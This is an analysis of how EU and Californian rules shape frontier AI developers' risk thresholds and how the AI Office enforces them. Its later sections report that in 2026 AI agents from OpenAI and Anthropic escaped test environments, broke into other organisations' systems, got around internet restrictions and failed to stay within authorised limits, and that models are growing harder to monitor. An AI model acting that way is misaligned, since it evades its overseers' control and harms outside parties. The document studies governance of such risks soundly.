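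Anthropic made the change six months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for these models. The change is therefore good evidence that signing the Code doesn't by itself prevent a company from loosening its policy, but weaker evidence of what companies will do now that the Commission can enforce those duties.

### xAI's limits measure safeguards

xAI has the most numerical policy of the four developers, but its limits on answers to restricted questions and on dishonesty mainly describe how a model behaves, not how capable it is.

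The limit of one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. A model that knows almost no biology and one that rivals a professional virologist would both pass if they answered 4 percent of the restricted questions, but the second model's answers would be far more useful to an attacker. The limit also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If a model answered 5 percent of restricted questions at random, someone who asked 20 of them would get at least one answer about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real refusals aren't random, but people who try to bypass them usually rephrase their questions.

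In the Code's terms, xAI's limits are closer to criteria for accepting risk than to systemic risk tiers, which must describe capabilities. As a signatory of the safety chapter, xAI must also give the AI Office tiers that do so. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, which records the limits, dates from the year xAI signed, so it can't show whether xAI changed either figure afterwards. A later change would be easy to recognise, because raising a limit from one in 20 to one in ten, for example, would clearly loosen it.

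## Do the lines come from Brussels, from California or from the developers?

The developers wrote most of the capability levels in their current frameworks. California supplied the figures OpenAI now uses for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU supplied a compulsory list of risks and much of the wording about how companies review their own policies. Each source also influenced the others, so these attributions are not equally certain.

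### What the developers had already promised

In 2025, before their scoring study for SaferAI, Lily Stelling and other researchers looked for passages relevant to each of the Code's safety and security measures in documents that companies had already published. They covered safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

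The drafters were therefore mostly working with familiar material. The study was not intended as a test of compliance and doesn't show that the companies already met the Code. A company's statement that it "may" invite outside testers provides some precedent for a duty to use them, but it promises much less than the Code requires.

Developers' policies offered the most precedent for capability thresholds, which most of the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already had. They offered the least for explicit limits on risk and for ways of discovering new dangers, and Stelling and colleagues later gave almost every company a low score in both areas.

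The chairs acknowledged in their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that "industry best practice, and the expertise and experience of providers" had informed the text.

Since then the borrowing has gone in both directions. The example framework by METR (2025) draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own comparison of company policies. Even a developer that copied a passage from it might not know whether the idea started in the Code or in a competitor's policy.

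### What changed between the third draft and the final text?

The third draft, of March 2025, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final text of July has ten. Most of the reduction comes from regrouping. For example, the draft had a separate commitment to assess whether the company's framework was still adequate, and the final text moves this duty into the commitment on the framework.

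Some changes of substance made the Code weaker, but at least one made it stronger:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to proceed | The comparison with the company's criteria must "inform" the decision | The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Risk that is already acceptable | Reduce it further "as appropriate" | The aim is to keep risk acceptable |
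| Protection against theft | At least level 3 on RAND's security scale, with higher levels to follow | The company names the attackers, who must include certain groups |
| Outside assessment | A separate commitment, covering risk assessments and model tests | Part of the rules on testing models |
| Retaliation against staff | A separate commitment not to retaliate | Part of the measure on a healthy risk culture |
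| Publication | Where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | If and insofar as necessary for the same purpose |

The change to the decision rule matters most for thresholds. Under the draft, a company could find its model's risk too high by its own criteria and in principle still go ahead after taking the result into account. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published third draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the draft did require companies to document how they would suspend development or deployment if they couldn't resolve a risk. But the final text is much clearer because it prohibits a company from proceeding when it finds the risk too high.

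Removing "further reduce" had the opposite effect. Suppose a developer's limit allows a 2 percent chance per year of a major cyberattack, its safeguards bring the estimate down to 1.9 percent, and a cheap extra filter would reduce it to 0.5 percent. The draft would have required the developer to consider the filter, but the final text does not because the estimate is already within the limit. The developer's choice of limit therefore matters more.

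The minimum security requirement changed little between the draft and the final text. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks protection against theft from level 1 to level 5. The draft set level 3 as the minimum and mentioned levels 4 and 5 as later goals. The final text drops the scale, but Siméon Campos judged that its requirements are still roughly level 3. The final text no longer includes the explicit expectation that companies would go beyond that level.

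CSET's complaint about the weak duty to publish also applies to the March draft, which already contained the condition. That draft no longer included key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office specific quantities to check. The chairs told participants not to expect them in the final version and said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

The draft also set no common limit on risk. Signatories were to compare their results with their own "pre-defined" acceptance criteria, much as they do now. This freedom to set their own limits, the most important discretion in the Code, therefore predates the last round of drafting, when critics were most worried about lobbying.

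### Did lobbying weaken the Code?

Companies lobbied for a weaker text and probably had better access than most other participants, but it is much harder to show which words they changed.

Thirteen experts drafted the Code, and about 1,000 participants could comment. The opening consultation received 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. But model providers were also invited to their own workshops with the chairs. The invited providers included 15 American technology companies, according to a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. Kroet (2025) reported in April, in the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that civil society groups, publishers and smaller businesses mostly took part by upvoting questions on an online platform.

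Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the third draft, where the chairs list provider workshops as a separate feature of the process. There was a good reason for the workshops, since the drafters needed to know what was technically feasible and only the providers had built such models, but the other participants had no equivalent.

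Some of the companies' demands are on record. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, was milder. It welcomed several improvements but objected to provisions it considered too complex, inflexible or "beyond AI Act requirements", arguing that they would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefits. It asked for more streamlining.

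The final text is shorter and simpler. But the chairs had already made streamlining a priority for the third draft, so the companies may have been asking for something the drafters wanted anyway. Convincing evidence of company influence would need a specific request from a company, a matching change, and no other likely reason for that change. The removal of RAND's scale might be an example, but the chairs could also have dropped it because a private organisation's scale is an awkward basis for a quasi-legal duty.

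Members of the European Parliament who had helped to write the AI Act also pressed the Commission. Fortune (2025) reported in March that they feared the EU would dilute the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. In a letter to the Commission, described in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they accused the code's drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act's rules on systemic risk. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, later said that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final version of the code.

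Benifei also said that "model providers obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He had reason to emphasise this, since he was arguing that companies now had no excuse for ignoring the Code. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused the companies of pressing the Commission to put the interests of a few American firms above those of other stakeholders. But some participants praised the process as inclusive and complained mainly that it was too fast and too technical, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

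Meta's refusal to sign suggests that lobbying had limits. The final Code kept outside evaluators and long testing periods, and Meta still considered it excessive. But the companies may have had their greatest influence through their existing policies rather than through lobbying. The drafters started from those policies, in which each developer set its own thresholds, so the Code was likely to leave the thresholds with the developers.

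### California's definition of catastrophe

California has a number where the EU has none. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as Senate Bill 53 or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- it is foreseeable and material;
- the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, would materially contribute to the harm;
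- the harm is large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cost more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property;
- the harm arises from a single incident;
- in that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

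The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, though some summaries mention only deaths. If a model gave expert help with a chemical attack that killed nobody but left 60 people with permanent lung damage, the attack would meet the definition.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

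California's lawmakers halved the casualty figure while they were debating the bill. An earlier California State Assembly analysis gives it as 100 people, and a later one as 50. The change shows that the number came from negotiation in Sacramento, not from a scientific estimate or from Europe.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same 50 deaths and $1 billion as examples of severe harm, far less than the harm named in its older Preparedness Framework. The AI Act and the Code contain no such figures, so OpenAI almost certainly got them from California. I think this is the clearest case of a government putting a number into a developer's policy.

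The number had limited effect, since OpenAI left its main capability levels nearly unchanged. The definition determines which disasters the company has to consider, but not how capable a model must be before the company acts or what probability of disaster is acceptable.

SB 53 also leaves open how probable a harm must be. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone to kill 60 people. The harm is large enough to count, but the law doesn't specify whether that chance is "material". The developer must publish how it assesses its thresholds, and it can decide for itself whether the risk is material.

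The single-incident condition excludes some large harms. If criminals used a model to run 200 separate frauds that each cost $10 million, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the limit.

### Did the Code shape California's law?

The Code could have influenced California's SB 53. Its third draft appeared in March 2025 and the final version in July, before the state legislature passed SB 53 in September. Both the Code and SB 53 call for developers to write a safety framework, explain their thresholds, report serious incidents and avoid punishing employees who raise concerns. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright, was also a lead writer of the expert report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned.

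That expert report is the more direct source. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn the report's recommendations into law.

The two texts also differ in details that copying would not explain. California requires developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code requires them to publish a summary only under certain conditions. SB 53 sets a higher compute threshold than the AI Act and doesn't cover manipulation. An early version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not, while the Code kept its outside evaluators.

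A common source, the developers' own policies, explains the similarities better. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, praised it for formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The company had also proposed a federal law that would require a public framework, system cards and whistleblower protections. If lawmakers in Brussels and California both started from the developers' policies, their rules would be similar even if neither had read the other's drafts.

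Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework shows where the two sets of rules differ in practice. It listed cyber offence, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control, which closely match California's categories, but not harmful manipulation, which the framework now covers. Anthropic may have added manipulation later, or left it out because the announcement was about California.

New York's RAISE Act is a less likely explanation for frameworks that companies published by mid-2026, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act as proposed set a narrower standard than California's law, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

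### Meta, the developer that refused

Meta is the best available comparison for the signatories, because it is a leading developer that had a framework before the Code, refused to sign, and has since revised that framework. It is still a poor control group, because the AI Act applies to its models in Europe whether or not it signs, and SB 53 applies to them in California. Comparing Meta with OpenAI or Google can therefore show the effect of signing the Code, but not what would have happened without the AI Act.

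A better test would need a frontier developer with little exposure to either regulator, but the Chinese developers that the Future of Life Institute examined had no public frameworks to compare.

Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February, five months before the final Code. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed on 7 April 2026 and mentions neither the Code nor SB 53.

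| | Meta, February 2025 | Meta, April 2026 | Signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Main test for a high or critical model | It could "uniquely enable" a threat | It could "substantially contribute" to one | Each company sets its own capability tiers |
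| Response at the critical level | Stop | Develop with mitigations | No proceeding while the risk is unacceptable |
| Response at the high level | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | The same rule |
| Models covered | Those exceeding the most advanced models | Those with high capabilities in a listed domain, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |

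**Manipulation is the clearest difference.** Google has a threshold for it, and OpenAI and Anthropic at least list it, but Meta's framework doesn't include it. Meta covers a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic and impossible without general-purpose AI, and if its effects are either immediate or beyond repair. It says that gradual harms are serious but belong to its other safety processes. Most manipulation would fail that test. This strengthens the case that the signatories included manipulation because of the Code, though a company that runs social networks may have its own reasons for leaving it out.

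Meta added loss of control as a risk domain although it had not signed the Code. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems, and the Code's definition lists the same abilities except "contain". The Code was only one of several possible reasons to add the domain, since California's law also covers models that evade control and other developers were already studying the danger, but the similar wording suggests that Meta drew on the Code.

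**Meta's rules for revising its framework are even closer to the Code.** Meta will update the document when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has seriously weakened the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it, and at least once every twelve months. The European Commission's final chapter sets out the same two grounds, in the same order, and the same twelve-month deadline, in almost the same words. Both also require the review to cover how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next twelve months. Meta is very unlikely to have written this independently.

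Meta publicly rejected the Code and refused to sign it, but its documentation still seems to borrow from it, as one would expect if the AI Office compares non-signatories with the Code anyway. Meta is therefore stronger evidence than a signatory that the EU changed developers' documentation.

Other passages seem to come from California. Meta uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it, as SB 53 does. It plans to let employees confidentially report dangers to public health or safety, and it will, where appropriate, give authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

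**California may also have lowered one of Meta's lines.** Meta's main standard in 2025 was whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor. The newer standard, "substantially contribute", only requires the model to be a material factor. If a group could hire a corrupt chemist for its attack, but a model would save it a year of work, the model would clearly be a material factor but not an essential one. The new standard would therefore apply, while the old one might not.

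SB 53 uses nearly the same standard as Meta's new one, covering models that "materially contribute" to deaths or damage. A framework that considered only models indispensable to an attack would have fit poorly with that law. Meta doesn't give this reason, and it could have concluded on its own that the old standard was too lenient. But the change affects the level of risk at which Meta acts, and the Code doesn't use the "materially contribute" test, so if a law caused the change, it was more likely California's.

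Meta relaxed its rules for models that cross its risk thresholds. According to its change log, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may now proceed with a model at either level if it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic had signed the Code and Meta had refused to, yet both loosened their policies in the same spring. Competition is a likelier explanation for both changes than anything in the Code.

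Meta's business had also changed. It had built its reputation on models whose parameters anyone could download, and the word "release" in its old framework suited that approach. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published with its new model Muse Spark, Meta says the standards cover open models, models available through an API, and closed models. Some of the rewording may reflect this wider range of products.

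**Meta publishes more numbers than OpenAI or Google do in the frameworks they have written since the Code.** This is odd, because the Code requires signatories to set measurable tiers and Meta has not signed it. Meta's cyber tests start with simple hacking challenges, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves less than 75 percent of the challenges in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only about 13 percent of attempts would reach 75 percent (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75), so this first filter is fairly sensitive.

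A model that passes the filter moves on to realistic challenges, and until those are finished Meta treats it as high risk and doesn't deploy it. It stays at that level if, for example, it breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off any standard alarms. Someone outside Meta could apply most of this procedure, but an outsider couldn't apply Google's "sufficient uplift" criterion.

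For loss of control, the first checkpoint includes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Models that reach a checkpoint face harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta. The company's rough measure of runaway progress is whether models max out new benchmarks within six months of publication, in several fields and at least twice within 18 months.

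Some of the limits are lenient. In Meta's example of acceptable results for a model above the moderate level, the model must refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of the dangerous biology questions in a test called BioTIER. The minimum falls to 40 percent when testers use typical methods of bypassing the safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 20 of 100 direct requests and to 60 of 100 that use those methods. xAI's published limit, on a different set of questions, was fewer than five in 100.

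## Can the Commission make a developer move its line?

The European Commission can't simply order a developer to adopt a particular capability level as its threshold. Since 2 August 2026, however, it has been able to demand a developer's reasoning, test its models, require stronger safeguards, remove a model from the EU market and impose fines. Any of these could push a developer to lower a threshold, but by late November the Commission had publicly used only its power to demand reasoning.

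### From questions to withdrawal

The AI Office exercises these powers and prefers to begin informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the office's "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where talks aren't enough.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require a provider to send documents and any other information needed to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to a legal commentary from Mondaq. For thresholds, the most useful information to request would be details that a Model Report can leave vague, such as the calculations behind a safety margin.

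If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also have independent experts carry out these evaluations (European Union, 2024).

Before August, developers could choose whether to give this access. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model, while The Decoder reported that it was harder to get Anthropic to cooperate over its Mythos model. According to IAPP, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that once the office had its enforcement powers, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

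Article 93 contains the powers that could most directly change a developer's conduct. In the text adopted in 2024, the Commission can request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, the second of which concerns the EU representatives of foreign providers;
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

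The first item doesn't include the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, so the Commission would need its own evaluation of the model before it could require safeguards against such a risk. It couldn't require them only because the reasoning in the company's documents was weak.

The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A company's promise to lower a capability threshold could thus become legally enforceable.

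The Commission can also fine a provider under Article 101 for an intentional or negligent infringement. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Providers also risk a fine if they ignore or mislead the AI Office when it asks for information, or obstruct an evaluation.

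The maximum fine, 3% of a year's turnover, is about eleven days' revenue. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion would pay at most €1.2 billion. If holding back a new model cost it €400 million a month, a delay of more than three months would cost more than the fine. For the largest developers, the possibility of losing the European market is therefore probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

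The scientific panel supports the AI Office but can't order a company to do anything. Under Article 90, it can alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission can then request information or evaluate the model, and can appoint panel members as evaluators. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

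### What if a signatory set its cyber tier too high?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a signatory sets its first cyber tier at hacking challenges that would take a median expert 40 hours, while most of its competitors act at eight. Its new model solves half of the 20-hour challenges. The company adds a 50% safety margin to get 30 hours, concludes that the model hasn't reached the tier, and sells it with ordinary filters.

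The AI Office would already hold the company's framework and Model Report, which the European Commission collects through its secure platform, EU SEND. It could compare them with those of other signatories, then use Article 91 to ask how the company chose 40 hours and which attacks it considered. An employee who believed the company had raised the tier to fit the model could report this confidentially through the Commission's new whistleblower tool.

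The office would rely mainly on Measure 4.1 of the Code, which requires tiers to be appropriate and the company to show how they keep risk acceptable. It could add that the framework isn't state of the art, since competitors act at a fifth of the company's level. The company could reasonably answer that benchmark scores are a poor guide to real attacks, and that competitors may have chosen eight hours out of caution, without evidence that such models are dangerous. The difference is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the company's tier is wrong.

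An evaluation under Article 92 could help settle the dispute. Independent testers might ask people with little hacking experience to break into 20 simulated company networks. If they broke into two without the model and nine with it, the model would have made novices several times more effective, even though the company's policy required no special safeguards for it. The office would still have to estimate how many criminals would use the model and how much damage they could do, because help for one novice isn't a risk to the EU as a whole.

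Breaking Measure 4.1 wouldn't in itself be illegal, because the Code is voluntary. To fine the company over the tier, the Commission would have to show that the company infringed Article 55 by failing to assess and mitigate a systemic risk. The breach would be useful evidence, and the company would lose its simplest way to demonstrate compliance.

The Commission would probably require safeguards for the model, such as identity checks for customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. The company could comply and still keep the 40-hour tier in its framework for the next model. The tier would change if the company offered to lower it, or if the Commission argued that the mitigation required a lower one. The company could challenge such a decision in the EU's courts.

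The case would be harder if the tier were sensible but the company accepted too much risk once its safeguards were in place, for example by allowing €300 million of expected damage a year from each model. Measure 4.2 wouldn't stop a company that stayed within its own limit. The AI Office would have no EU limit to cite, so it would have to argue that the company's limit was unreasonable, perhaps by comparing it with the limits of other signatories or the risks society tolerates from other technologies.

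A company that hasn't signed the Code would face the same powers but a different argument:

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The AI Office already has the framework and Model Report | The AI Office has what the company submitted to explain its measures, and can request more |
| Standard | The Code's measures, as a way of meeting Article 55 | Article 55 itself, with the Code as a comparison |
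| Likely defence | The tier is appropriate and justified | Other methods give adequate protection |
| Size of a fine | The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account | The company has no such commitments to cite |

The difference is largest where the Code is more specific than the Act. For example, Meta hasn't signed the Code, and its framework doesn't cover harmful manipulation. The AI Office could tell a signatory that manipulation is on the Code's compulsory list. With Meta, it would first have to establish that manipulation was a systemic risk of the model in question.

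### The requests of August and November

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests.

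More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The Commission initially named no recipients, but on 9 October Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients.

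The safety questions were about procedure. The office asked what protections the companies had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. It also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work. This could affect thresholds indirectly, since better tests make a company more likely to notice when a model has crossed one.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether they were legally binding. According to Mondaq, requests to model providers are binding, but under the separate rules for certain AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request.

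In early November the AI Office was still analysing the companies' answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

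The office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changes in risk assessment comes closest to thresholds. As far as is publicly known, the office hasn't asked any developer to justify where it sets a tier or how much risk it accepts.

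The Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In late November, Uuk still described the Commission as gathering information.

### How the Commission interprets the Code

The Commission can also influence developers by explaining what the Code's vague terms mean. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for systemic risk. The analysis covers how to interpret the commitment and what companies should do first.

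The analysis concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing how it handles risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the arrangements are adequate. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read a rule so that it has practical effect. It compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

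The AI Office could use a checklist like this to ask developers specific questions. Google's public framework, for example, doesn't name a body that can block a release, so the office could ask Google which body holds each of the four responsibilities.

The same method would give less certain results for acceptance criteria. Under *effet utile*, a tier so high that no foreseeable model could reach it would be hard to defend, because the duty to set tiers would have no practical effect. Proportionality could protect a small developer from an expensive method of estimating risk. But neither principle can determine whether 8 hours is a better threshold than 12, or how much expected damage is acceptable. An official interpretation could rule out extreme choices and require better reasons, but the developer would still choose the level, and the interpretation wouldn't bind the Court of Justice.

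### Did EU law influence the decisions of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations' systems during tests. The decisions that followed are a useful test of EU influence because the companies had to choose between safety and speed while the Commission was gaining its powers.

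The Commission's influence is easiest to see in incident reporting. On 31 July, a Commission official said both companies had told it about the incidents before they became public, Euronext reported. This fits the companies' duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents, though they might have briefed regulators anyway before such embarrassing announcements. Virkkunen later said the Commission had learned of other cases from the press, which suggests that reporting was incomplete.

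There is much less evidence that the EU influenced the decisions to pause. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, six days before the AI Office sent its first requests, so the Commission had not yet used its formal powers when OpenAI made the decision. OpenAI paused more training in September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. It attributes its stricter procedures to the July attack.

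OpenAI also shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Measure 4.2 would support holding the model back if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable. But the reported reason was the test results, and OpenAI had applied its own Preparedness Framework to the original Astra.

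EU rules were probably not the main cause of the pauses, which affected OpenAI's training and releases everywhere. If they had been, I would expect OpenAI to have delayed the model only in Europe, or to have acted just after a request from the Commission. The AI Office may still have influenced OpenAI in confidential talks, and the threat of enforcement may have made a pause easier to justify internally. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause, including the damage its agents had already caused. Virkkunen pointed out that several US states were also investigating.

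It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product is on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

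Under that interpretation, the Act would cover a developer's testing only once containment failed. That would be too late to prevent the incident, although the Code expects signatories to manage risk during development. The dispute matters less once a company sells the model in the EU, because its Model Report must justify accepting the risk, and a justification that ignored an earlier escape would be hard to defend.

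Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that warnings about AI's dangers might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Her rule is a political opinion that the AI Office can't enforce, because it is stricter than Measure 4.2, which takes account of safeguards.

### Is the AI Office too small or too cautious?

Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July the Commission announced that 38 more people would monitor AI companies, the Associated Press reported (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

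Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 new staff joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, half that number. That is about eight people for each of the ten or so developers that received the safety questions, and they also have to read reports, prepare evaluations and deal with companies' lawyers.

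Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency provides support. The office can also draw on the scientific panel, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Outside experts are a sensible way to add capacity quickly, but permanent staff still have to decide what to test and whether the results justify a measure.

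The office may not have to rely on the companies' own test results for much longer. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself. This would help with a case like the 40-hour tier, because the Commission needs its own evaluation before it can require mitigation. In an open letter in November, the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as compute and test results.

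Some members of the European Parliament thought the law was a problem as well as the staffing, and warned that EU rules were inadequate for models such as Mythos. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, replied that the EU's cybersecurity framework was "designed to be future-proof" and now needed proper implementation, according to Agence Europe.

Other critics want the office to use its existing powers more firmly. Before August, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to enforce the rules "with confidence and resolve", as Tech Policy Press reported. The signatories of the November letter asked the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

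Virkkunen replies that information requests always come first and the Commission can open investigations afterwards. This is a fair defence after three months, since a badly prepared case could fail in court and make the next one harder. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. Virkkunen's defence will become less convincing if the answers to the November questions reveal serious problems and the office only sends more questions.

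The Commission may also hesitate because of pressure from Washington, where the Trump administration has increasingly criticised the EU's digital rules. It still fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July. But that law prohibits specific conduct by large platforms, whereas a case about a risk threshold would depend on contested tests and on the meaning of "acceptable". The Commission might therefore avoid a dispute about where an American company's thresholds should be, even though it is willing to fine one.
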